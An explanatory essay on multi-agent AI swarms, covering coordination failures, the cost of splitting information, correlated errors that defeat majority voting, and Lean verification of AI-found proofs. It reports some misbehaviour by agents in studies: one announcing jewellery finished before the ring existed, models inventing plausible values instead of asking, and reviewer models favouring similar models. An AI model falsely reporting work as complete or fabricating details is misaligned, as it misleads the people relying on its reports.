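Gemini had the highest score, 0.32, which was low more because of failed jobs than because of wasted effort in the successful ones. Gemini failed 48% of its jobs, and each failed job counts as zero. On the jobs it completed, 61% of actions were useful, and 61% of 52% is about 32%. Shu and colleagues therefore read the score too harshly when they present it as evidence that less than a third of Gemini's actions contributed to success. The 61% may be somewhat generous, though, because the researchers told the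 judge to count an action as useful even if it was only somewhat helpful.

### The fact that nobody asks for

A shared record cannot help with a fact that no agent writes down. For example, an agent saving encryption keys may assume they are still 16 bytes long, and another agent that knows the length has changed may not realise it needs to tell anyone.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much two agents lose when they have to share information. They used 32 puzzles, including mazes, seating plans and questions about networks, that a capable model can usually solve by itself. In the paired version, two copies of the model each received part of the information, and neither part was enough to find the answer. They could exchange messages up to a limit of 50 turns. The researchers then calculated:

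collaboration tax = average score with all the information − average score as a pair

Scores run from 0 to 1, and each average comes from 50 attempts. If one agent scores 0.9 on a maze and the pair scores 0.6, the tax is 0.3, or a third of the lone agent's score. The method separates the difficulty of coordinating from the difficulty of the maze, because the same model has already solved the maze alone. To make the comparison fairer, the lone agent could revise its answer once.

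The researchers tested 11 models from seven companies. Every model lost the largest share of its score on spatial puzzles, such as mazes, and the smallest on constraint puzzles, such as seating plans. One wrong step in a maze can ruin the rest of the route, while a wrong answer about one link in a network may leave the other answers unaffected.

Failed conversations usually lacked at least one of four steps.

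| What the agents should do | How one pair failed to do it |
|---|---|
| State only facts that one of them has | An agent swapped the rows and columns of its street map and reported walls where there were none |
| Ask for missing facts | Two agents took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, asked for none and got 1 of 12 answers right |
| Combine both sets of information | Two agents in a maze agreed on the first move and ended the conversation |
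| Work through the answer again before accepting it | An agent combined the maps, proposed a route and ended the conversation before its partner could check it |

At least two of these steps were missing in 67% of failed runs, and all four were missing in 22%. In another 13% of failed runs, all four were present. A judge model labeled the steps, and its labels matched those of human experts fairly well for the first three steps and less well for the last.

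Sun and colleagues then added an instruction for each step to the agents' prompts. This raised the pairs' average score by 0.079 and recovered about 38% of the tax (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%). When they left out one instruction at a time, the share recovered fell to 10% without the instruction to work through the answer again, 18% without the one about asking questions, and 28% without the one about sticking to known facts. Leaving out the instruction to combine information made almost no difference (36%).

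That last result is surprising, because failure to combine information had been the best single predictor of a large tax. Perhaps an agent that has to work through the whole answer again will usually combine the information anyway. The confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the instructions with certainty, but a volunteer project could add all four to its prompts with almost no extra work.

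In research that Albayaydh and colleagues review, models working alone tended to invent a plausible value when a request left out a detail that a tool needed, even though they could have asked for it. Agents in a swarm have more occasions to do this, because each time the work is divided, some of the details end up in another agent's context.

The collaboration tax measures only the performance lost by splitting information, not any time saved or extra material read, so it does not show whether a swarm is worth using. A principal with one of these puzzles would do better to give all the information to one agent. The tax is most relevant to jobs too large for one context window, where some split is unavoidable, but nobody has yet measured it on such jobs or with more than two agents.

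### Merging the results and knowing when to stop

Software developers have tools that flag a conflict when two people edit the same line, but these tools can miss incompatible edits in different files. If one agent writes 32-byte keys and another agent's code expects 16-byte keys, both edits merge cleanly and the library fails when someone uses it.

In Cursor's two attempts to rebuild SQLite, the new swarm had far fewer conflicts than the old one. This improvement may have come largely from agents saving fewer, more complete pieces of work. The new swarm made far fewer commits (saved sets of changes), so conflicts per commit may have fallen only slightly. The old swarm made more commits than there were lines in its finished program, while the new one ended with about ten lines per commit.

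A team may fail to put the parts together even when they exist. Gemini teams in AgentWorld met 71.5% of their checkpoints on average but finished only 52% of their jobs. Shu and colleagues interpret this as agents starting well and failing at late coordination. But if completed jobs count as 100%, teams met only about 41% of the checkpoints on average in the jobs they failed, so many of them probably got into trouble well before the final assembly.

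Some agents stopped while work remained. In AgentWorld, one announced that seven pieces of jewellery were finished before the jeweller had made the ring. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's coding swarm used a separate judge agent to decide at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. A judge helps only if it has a reliable test of completion, such as running the program. If it reads only the workers' reports, it may accept their mistakes.

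Groups of agents that debate a question can stop too early by agreeing on a wrong answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates on subjects such as medicine, finance and coding, and nearly half ended with the wrong answer. The researchers used the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round to build a taxonomy of what went wrong. Agents failed to correct a mistake in 94.9% of these debates, and there were problems with how the group reached agreement in 83.4%. The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because almost any debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct a mistake.

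Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Errors appeared in 91.2% of those debates too, and mistakes in reasoning were equally frequent in both groups, at 35%. The large differences were in what happened after an error. Agents kept a wrong understanding of the question across several rounds in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones.

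These gaps may be somewhat exaggerated because the labels for failed debates came from summaries of what had gone wrong, while the model that labelled successful debates was not given their outcomes. The agents also ran on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may recover more often. Even so, the results suggest that checking an answer before a group settles on it would help more than adding rounds of discussion.

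### Large coding projects

The browser project was much larger than any of these experiments. Lin's own post, also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes hundreds of agents working at once on a single project and writing over a million lines of code. They used trillions of tokens. If these figures describe the same work, each line took about a million tokens, most of which must have gone on planning, reading, failed attempts and discarded code. The number of lines is a poor measure of how well the program works.

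A smaller team built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same code with little supervision. The copies wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Running the model cost about $20,000, or roughly $10 per session and 20 cents per line.

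Compiler development suits a group of agents because each agent can compile an existing program, run it and check the output, so it can often find out quickly if another agent's change has broken something. Agents summarising medical studies have no such test. Two of them may define "severe illness" differently, and the merged summary may still read well.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried to find the best number of agents for building web applications. The title refers to a book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The researchers had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Larger teams used more tokens in total. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, so the researchers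 call eight the most efficient size.

Tokens per agent can fall as a team grows even while the total rises, and in these tests a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. The rise in tokens per agent after eight agents is more informative. In Ord's formula, tokens per agent are proportional to N^(−λ), so they keep falling as long as λ is above zero. If they rise, each agent has more to read and write than in a smaller team, and the job will probably take longer as well as use more tokens. A larger team could still be worthwhile if it built better applications, but this part of the study measured only tokens.

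Wu and colleagues also tested a team in which a coordinator assigns specialised roles and handles most of the communication. Its applications had 84% of the required functions on average, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an existing framework that gives agents fixed roles, using the same model. But the new team used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long, so better coordination may explain only part of the gain.

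The coordinated team did slightly better than Claude Code, the Anthropic coding tool that represented the single-agent approach in this test, with 85.7% of the functions compared with 82.0%, but it took about a third longer. The two appear to have used similar numbers of tokens, though at least one token count must be wrong, because it gives 1,174 tokens for an application with 1,070 lines of working code. For jobs of this size, the study gives little reason to choose a team over one good agent.

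### Is good coordination a matter of design or a skill?

Better rules and software should fix coordination failures that arise because people organise swarms badly. But if the cause is that models are poor at working together, better models may succeed with hardly any organisation. According to Fortune (2026), Cursor credits its progress both to smarter models that stay coherent for longer and to its own software, which the company says keeps hundreds of agents from descending into chaos.

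In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue for the design explanation. They treat coordination as a layer that a designer can change without changing the agents. This layer covers who can message whom, who makes decisions, when agents wait for each other, how their outputs combine and when they stop.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's argument draws on a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, who examined more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as communication breakdowns; and inadequate checking. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that 79% of failures came from specification and coordination problems, not from the limits of the underlying model. If that figure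 covers the first two groups, inadequate checking accounts for about a fifth of failures.

The taxonomy is limited as evidence about current swarms because its runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026, *ToMAS*). Ishfaq and Melo also found that failures in the misalignment group often did not involve one agent misjudging another. They set aside 258 of the 423 failures they first listed because the other "agent" was only a program that ran code. In a later pass through 242 failures from other frameworks, they could clearly turn only 39 into a question about what another agent knew, believed or intended.

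It is also hard to infer the cause of a failure from where it happened. Suppose an agent receives an unclear instruction and guesses what it means. A researcher could reasonably blame either the instruction or the model, since a better model might have asked for clarification.

Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the arrangement give better evidence about how to design a swarm. Cursor's two SQLite swarms are a striking example, though the company changed several things at once. The prompts that recovered about 38% of the collaboration tax are a cleaner example because only the instructions changed. They also blur the distinction between the model and the arrangement, since the agents were evidently able to ask questions and check answers but often did not until the prompt told them to.

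Other experiments found smaller effects. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had one model answer 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, in five arrangements with the same tools and prompts. Three of their five predictions about the pattern of errors were correct, but no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

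In Pitre and colleagues' debates, adding a hierarchy, assigning explicit roles or increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not measurably reduce the overall failure rate. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required several facts. This design choice adds information rather than improving how agents work together. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that many comparisons of swarms mix up these two effects, because a more elaborate arrangement often gives agents access to more information.

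The main evidence for skill is that stronger models lose less when they work together. In the collaboration tax experiments, the weakest models lost about half their solo score, and the loss shrank steadily as capability rose. Two of the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did better as a pair than alone on puzzles with constraints. AgentWorld also gave every model the same prompts and tools, and success ranged from 20% to 52%. But that range includes differences in planning and following the game's rules, which would matter even if the models played alone.

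A weak partner can hold back a strong model. GPT-5 paired with the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on the puzzles, depending on which model went first. Without the other model, GPT-5 scored 0.93 and GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35. The mixed pair therefore did better than the midpoint of 0.64 but clearly worse than GPT-5 without its weaker partner. A project that uses cheap models to save money could lose some of its best model's ability if the cheap models hold facts that the best one needs.

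The Minecraft experimenters also saw different models behave differently. When a bug stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT-6.1 Sol agents found the cause and shared workarounds, while several Claude Opus 5.5 agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In the strategy game Mindustry, the GPT team won six of seven matches, but if the teams were equally good, it would still win at least six about one time in sixteen. Even if the GPT team was better, it may have been better at the game rather than at cooperating.

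Training experiments could provide more direct evidence, but the published results are limited. OpenAI has not separated the effect of training its models together from their general improvement. Ishfaq and Melo tried to train a small model on their 39 questions. Every version, including the untrained one, answered the same 2 of 28 test questions correctly. They later found that the training had barely changed the model, so the result does not show whether cooperation can be taught this way.

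A fairer test of the two explanations would give an older and a newer model the same jobs, each in both a poor and a good arrangement, with the same information and token budget. Researchers would also need to know how each model scores when working alone, because newer models are better at most things. The invented scores below show what each explanation would predict.

| | Older model | Newer model, if design matters most | Newer model, if skill matters most |
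|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 65 | 75 | 75 |
| Good arrangement | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Poor arrangement | 40 | 50 | 68 |

If design matters most, the newer model loses 25 points in the poor arrangement, as the older one did. It loses only 7 points if skill matters most, because the agents work around the poor arrangement.

Finding out how the newer model became better at cooperating would take another experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a model for the same amount of time, one alone and one with other agents, then test both with unfamiliar partners in an unfamiliar arrangement. If the copy trained with others did better on this test but no better when working alone, it would have learned a general skill for cooperating. If it did better only in the arrangement it had trained in, it would have learned to follow that one design. Researchers outside the large companies could do this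 with open-weight models, although the results might not carry over to the strongest models.

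## Combining answers when agents make the same mistakes

An agent that copies 100 figures from medical studies into a table, and gets each one right 99% of the time, has only a 37% chance of producing an error-free table. In general, an agent that gets each of n steps right with probability p gets them all right with probability p^n. Even at 99.9% accuracy per figure, about one table in ten would contain an error.

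A swarm can reduce this risk by giving the same step to several agents and taking the majority answer. Suppose three agents are each wrong 5% of the time. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. This assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely.

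The timing of the vote also matters. If three agents vote on every figure in the table, the chance of an error-free table rises from 37% to 97%. If each agent fills in a whole table and they vote only at the end, at least two of the three tables are error-free just 30% of the time, so there is usually no correct majority.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used step-by-step voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

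For each move, the system asks several agents the same question. Each agent sees the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the position that results. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, then:

chance that a step is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

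The chance of finishing without an error is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. The table gives the lead needed for a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle.

| Wrong votes | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 10 |

The required lead, k, can stay small because each vote added to it makes a wrong decision far less likely. If one vote in 100 is wrong, raising k by one cuts the risk about 99-fold.

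Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. It also discarded answers that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens. Long answers usually came from agents that had become confused, and about 10% of them were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the agents didn't have to plan. Each step had one right answer, and software could check exactly whether the agents' answers matched. An agent needed to know only the previous move and the current position. As the researchers acknowledge, a short program can also solve the puzzle. Checking whether a medical study meets a fixed list of criteria is a fairly similar task, but interpreting a set of conflicting studies is not.

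The researchers also tested whether errors were independent by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong in both runs. But at an error rate near one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten mistakes, so the test could have missed a moderate overlap.

Some agents made the same mistakes in the full run. One step took 18 votes because some agents read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and thought disk 14 was on top when it was disk 2. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the agents made the same illegal move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so the system counted their answers separately. If they had written down the same position, the vote would have been closer. If most agents had misread the list in the same way, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

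### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies step-by-step voting to office work, such as checking invoices against contracts. The researchers work at Lyzr, a company that develops agents, and named their system after a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. Five agents running on cheap models from different companies all do each small task. Software groups their answers by meaning and chooses the largest group's answer. If fewer than 60% agree, it adds agents, up to 13 in total, before choosing. The researchers report that this cut errors from 5% of tasks to 3.4 per million.

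The researchers derive that figure in an appendix, using the formula for independent votes. Counting errors this rare would take millions of tasks with known answers, and they report no such count. For 13 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives about 1 error per million, not the reported 3.4. For nine agents, it gives 33, while the researchers report 80.

The assumption of independence makes a much larger difference. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between errors by different companies' models at about 0.08, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that the models always fail together. They also give a formula for correlated votes, where ρ is the correlation:

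error rate = (1 − ρ) × error rate of independent votes + ρ × error rate of one agent

If the correlation between the agents' errors (ρ) were 0.08, 13 agents would make about 4,000 errors per million. That is more than a thousand times the claimed rate, though still a twelfth of the rate for one agent. The researchers also claim that 11 agents could meet the standard with a correlation as high as 0.99, but even with no correlation, 11 agents would make about 5.8 errors per million, which is too many to meet it.

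Adding agents when a vote is close does not correct mistakes that all the agents share. If the first five agents misread an invoice in the same way, their vote is unanimous, so the system accepts the wrong answer without adding more agents. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot correct such errors.

### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Suppose each agent is still wrong 5% of the time, but 2% of questions mislead every agent. On the other 98%, each agent errs independently about 3.1% of the time. The table compares this case with fully independent errors.

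| Agents voting | Wrong if all errors are independent | Wrong if 2 points are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.03% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 2.00% |

Three votes remove most of the independent errors, and further votes add almost no improvement. The error rate stays at 2% or higher however many votes are taken. Even at 2%, a table of 100 figures has only a 13% chance of being entirely correct.

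*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the error rate also has a floor when questions vary smoothly in how misleading they are, even if they don't mislead every agent. In the paper's model, each agent's hidden score determines whether it errs. If agents are wrong 5% of the time and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, combining an unlimited number of votes would still give the wrong answer 1% of the time.

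A common rule of thumb converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 independent attempts. At the same correlation, a thousand attempts would count as 3.3, so a very large swarm would have little more voting power than a handful of agents.

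### How often models fail together

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

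Models agreed on more of their wrong answers when they came from the same company or were more accurate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Some agreement is expected because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, but this harms a vote as much as agreement caused by a flaw in the models.

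Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

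The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of this. Similarity is also a problem when models act as reviewers, because the reviewers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

Both studies used models that are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It counted how often all the models were wrong on the same question, since no vote can then choose the right answer.

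| Test | Models | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Difficult programming problems | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, written answers | Not all the same models | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

When Chen removed the options from the science questions, joint failures appeared. With options, a model that knows nothing can still guess correctly, and 52 models are very unlikely to all guess wrong. Multiple-choice tests may therefore hide joint failures that would matter in a medical review or a mathematical proof, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers.

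The counts are small, so the true rate on the mathematics test could be between 3% and 8%. A faulty answer key or grader could also explain some of the failures. Chen's first grading program got one model's score wrong by 26 percentage points, and he had to regrade everything.

Chen also found that correlations between pairs of models don't reliably predict how often all the models fail together. On the mathematics test, a standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, less than half the observed 5.2%. Chen proves that groups of three or more models can have identical pairwise correlations but different rates of joint failure. A project that wants to know how often all its agents will fail together therefore has to test the whole group on questions with known answers.

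The most recent result is even less favorable to voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The comparison slightly favors the best model, because the researchers could identify it only after marking the answers. But luck in that choice probably can't explain the whole six-point gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the correct answer was nearly always available but often lost the vote.

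### How discussion can spread a mistake

Suppose two agents misread the dose in a medical study and a third reads it correctly. If they compare answers, the third may decide its own answer is wrong, even though the others have offered no new evidence. All three would then agree, but their agreement would be no better evidence than the first two votes were.

Something similar often happened in the debates Pitre and colleagues studied. Many failures began in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Reasoning errors became less common in that round, but problems with how the group reached agreement became more common. After agreeing too early, groups were about 2.8 times as likely as comparable groups to ignore a tool's result and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction.

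Teams of seven made fewer reasoning errors than teams of three but suppressed correct minority answers more often. Perhaps an agent is more likely to abandon its answer when six others disagree than when two do.

Debate also did badly in *SLMJury* (2026), in which small models judged whether answers were right. The best debate reached 87.0% accuracy, while the same model judging alone reached 87.8%. When models of different designs debated, their best result was 84.5%, 3.3 points below their strongest member. With voting, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

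Discussion can help when agents have different facts to share. This may be why debating peers beat a lone agent on web research in experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues. When debating agents have all read the full question, their messages contain mostly arguments and opinions, and a confident wrong answer can spread as easily as a correct one.

### Which remedies work?

Choosing models from different companies instead of the same one only slightly reduces the correlation between their errors. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between the errors of models from the same company and 0.46 between those of models from different companies. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. All four correlations are far above the 0.08 in *The Six Sigma Agent*, although the tasks were different.

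Mixing models can reduce accuracy if some are much weaker than others. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 2 points below the group's best member on a mixed set of questions and 10 points below it on a harder set, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When the models had similar accuracy, three different ones scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the single best model. A similar test on mathematics found a gain of 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

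Closely related models can also dominate a vote. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models answered questions about images, and five of them belonged to the same family, Qwen2.5-VL. On 2.5% of the questions, errors shared within that family helped outvote the best model's correct answer. Giving each family one vote would limit each family's influence but would not help when different families make the same mistake.

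Combining different models may be more useful for forecasts than for questions with a single right answer, because averaging can offset one model's overestimate with another's underestimate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which a group of twelve models forecast about as well as a crowd of 925 people. That result does not show that the group forecast better than its best member.

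Changing only the prompts seems to help less. In *Model Capability Dominates*, a researcher entering a mathematics competition told copies of a model to use different strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards. This did not improve the vote, and the choice of model mattered much more. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording a prompt to avoid errors caused by one wording. Rewording might have helped the agents that read the list of disks backwards, but it cannot supply knowledge that a model lacks.

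Giving agents separate evidence is more promising when the source may be wrong. If five agents read a journal article with a misprinted dose, they will all report the wrong dose. If one of them reads the trial's public registration instead, the difference exposes the error. Each agent needs enough evidence to answer alone, because agents that hold only fragments incur the collaboration tax when they combine them. Retrieval improved results in Pitre and colleagues' debates by giving agents access to more evidence, so the gain does not show what happens when each agent has a different source.

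Taking votes before discussion keeps the agents' first answers independent of each other's messages. A correct minority still loses the vote, as when two agents misread a dose and one reads it correctly. But the early votes record a disagreement that later discussion could have erased. Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving disagreement before a group reaches consensus. They base this advice on failed debates and have not shown that it prevents failures.

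A record of dissent is most useful if someone acts on it. In an example from Patel and colleagues, agents split three to two over how serious a security flaw was, and the split led to a human review. In the Colombian law results, at least one model was nearly always right, which suggests that a good verifier could gain a lot from such records. A proof checker can pick out a correct answer even if only one agent in a hundred finds it, but a person reviewing medical evidence has to investigate each disagreement.

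Even a careful review of every split vote would miss most of the errors in the earlier example. Suppose three agents answer 1,000 questions and each is wrong on 5% of them, including 2% where a shared mistake leads all three to the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 87 questions, and the majority will be wrong on about three of those. The other 20 errors will be among the 913 questions on which the agents agree.

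A project therefore needs to check some unanimous answers too. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of the 20 errors. Correcting those two makes little difference, but they may reveal a common cause, such as agents reading micrograms as milligrams. The project can then correct that mistake throughout the work.

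## Work that software can check: mathematical proofs

A strict verifier, unlike a vote, can pick out a correct answer that only one agent finds. Suppose 10,000 agents each submit a proof of the same conjecture, and only one proof is correct. A verifier that accepts correct proofs and nothing else would find it, and the other 9,999 attempts would waste only computing time.

The larger the swarm, the stricter the verifier has to be. If 10,000 agents each submit a proof and only one is correct, a verifier that wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000 will accept about ten faulty proofs along with the correct one. An accepted proof picked at random will then be faulty about nine times in ten. With 100 agents, the chance of accepting any faulty proof would be only about one in ten. Checking also has to take little human effort, since nobody could read thousands of long proofs.

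### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that computer code is correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first has to define "even": a number n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. They then write the claim using that definition. The proof starts with two even numbers, a = x + x and b = y + y, and shows that a + b = (x + y) + (x + y). Each step needs a justification, including the rearrangement of the terms.

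A small part of the software, the kernel, checks every justification against basic rules of logic. The agents that find the proof therefore don't need to be reliable. They can guess, copy or use a faulty search program, and the kernel will still reject a proof with a gap in it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs, like any other software. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

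A proof that passes the kernel can still mislead people. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, describes the main ways this happens.

| Weak point | What can go wrong | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra axioms | The file assumes the hard part instead of proving it | A Lean command lists every axiom behind a theorem |
| Placeholders | The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and everything built on it goes through | The same command reveals it |
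| Shortcuts | Some commands leave part of the checking to the compiler, which is a much larger program than the kernel | Look for these commands, or check the proof with another program |
| The statement | The theorem in the file is not the one people had in mind | Somebody who knows the subject has to read it |

The last weakness is the hardest to remove. Lean would accept a proof that every even number greater than 4 and less than 4 is the sum of two primes, because no number meets both conditions. This contradiction is obvious, but similar ones can be hard to spot in a long list of assumptions. Lean's conventions can also mislead a newcomer, because a formula that looks right on paper may mean something else in Lean. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

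Such mistakes are more likely to matter in a large swarm. If the statement is accidentally easier than the real problem, one of thousands of agents may find and prove the easier version. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat, Rute and Hernández (2025) distinguished this problem from proofs that trick the checker. Extra software can help catch those tricks, but people still have to confirm that the statement is right.

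The largest test of these safeguards came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read, but the formal statement of the hypothesis was short and already public. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described how they wrote that statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

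Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the code proved the Mathlib version of the Riemann hypothesis. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that someone rebuilt the whole proof on an isolated machine and got an identical file. Two independent checking programs accepted the exported proof in about 3 and 28 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Sutherland also tried using the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably expose a badly written definition.

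The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. According to their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checking programs have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. This conclusion also depends on the experts having read the statement correctly, but a short statement that specialists wrote a year earlier is much easier to trust than one an agent writes along with its proof.

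### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

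The institute's statement lists four versions of the problem, A to D, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. A and B require a proof that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, while C and D require an example in which it does not. C and D also allow a smooth outside force, such as stirring, to act on the fluid. A and C could both be true, because A concerns a fluid with no outside force.

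OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents found a solution. On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The researchers had a new internal model that was doing unusually well at mathematics, so they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers divided them into groups, and each agent could message only others in its group.

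Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the motion stays smooth, while others looked for a breakdown. The researchers also gave the system easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found that such a fluid can develop a singularity even with no outside force.

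This success led the researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The group that succeeded had received ideas this way and ran about 10,000 agents at once.

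Keeping the groups apart at first probably helped. If all the agents had shared one conversation, an attractive but mistaken idea could have spread to all of them, as happened in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied. The swarm did the mathematics, but people decided when to share ideas and which problem deserved more agents.

The agents reached a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. They showed that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity when a smooth force acts on it. This is version C of the problem, and their result also covers version D. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

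| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Tokens written | About 130 billion | About 300 billion |
| Tokens per message | About 48,000 | About 61,000 |

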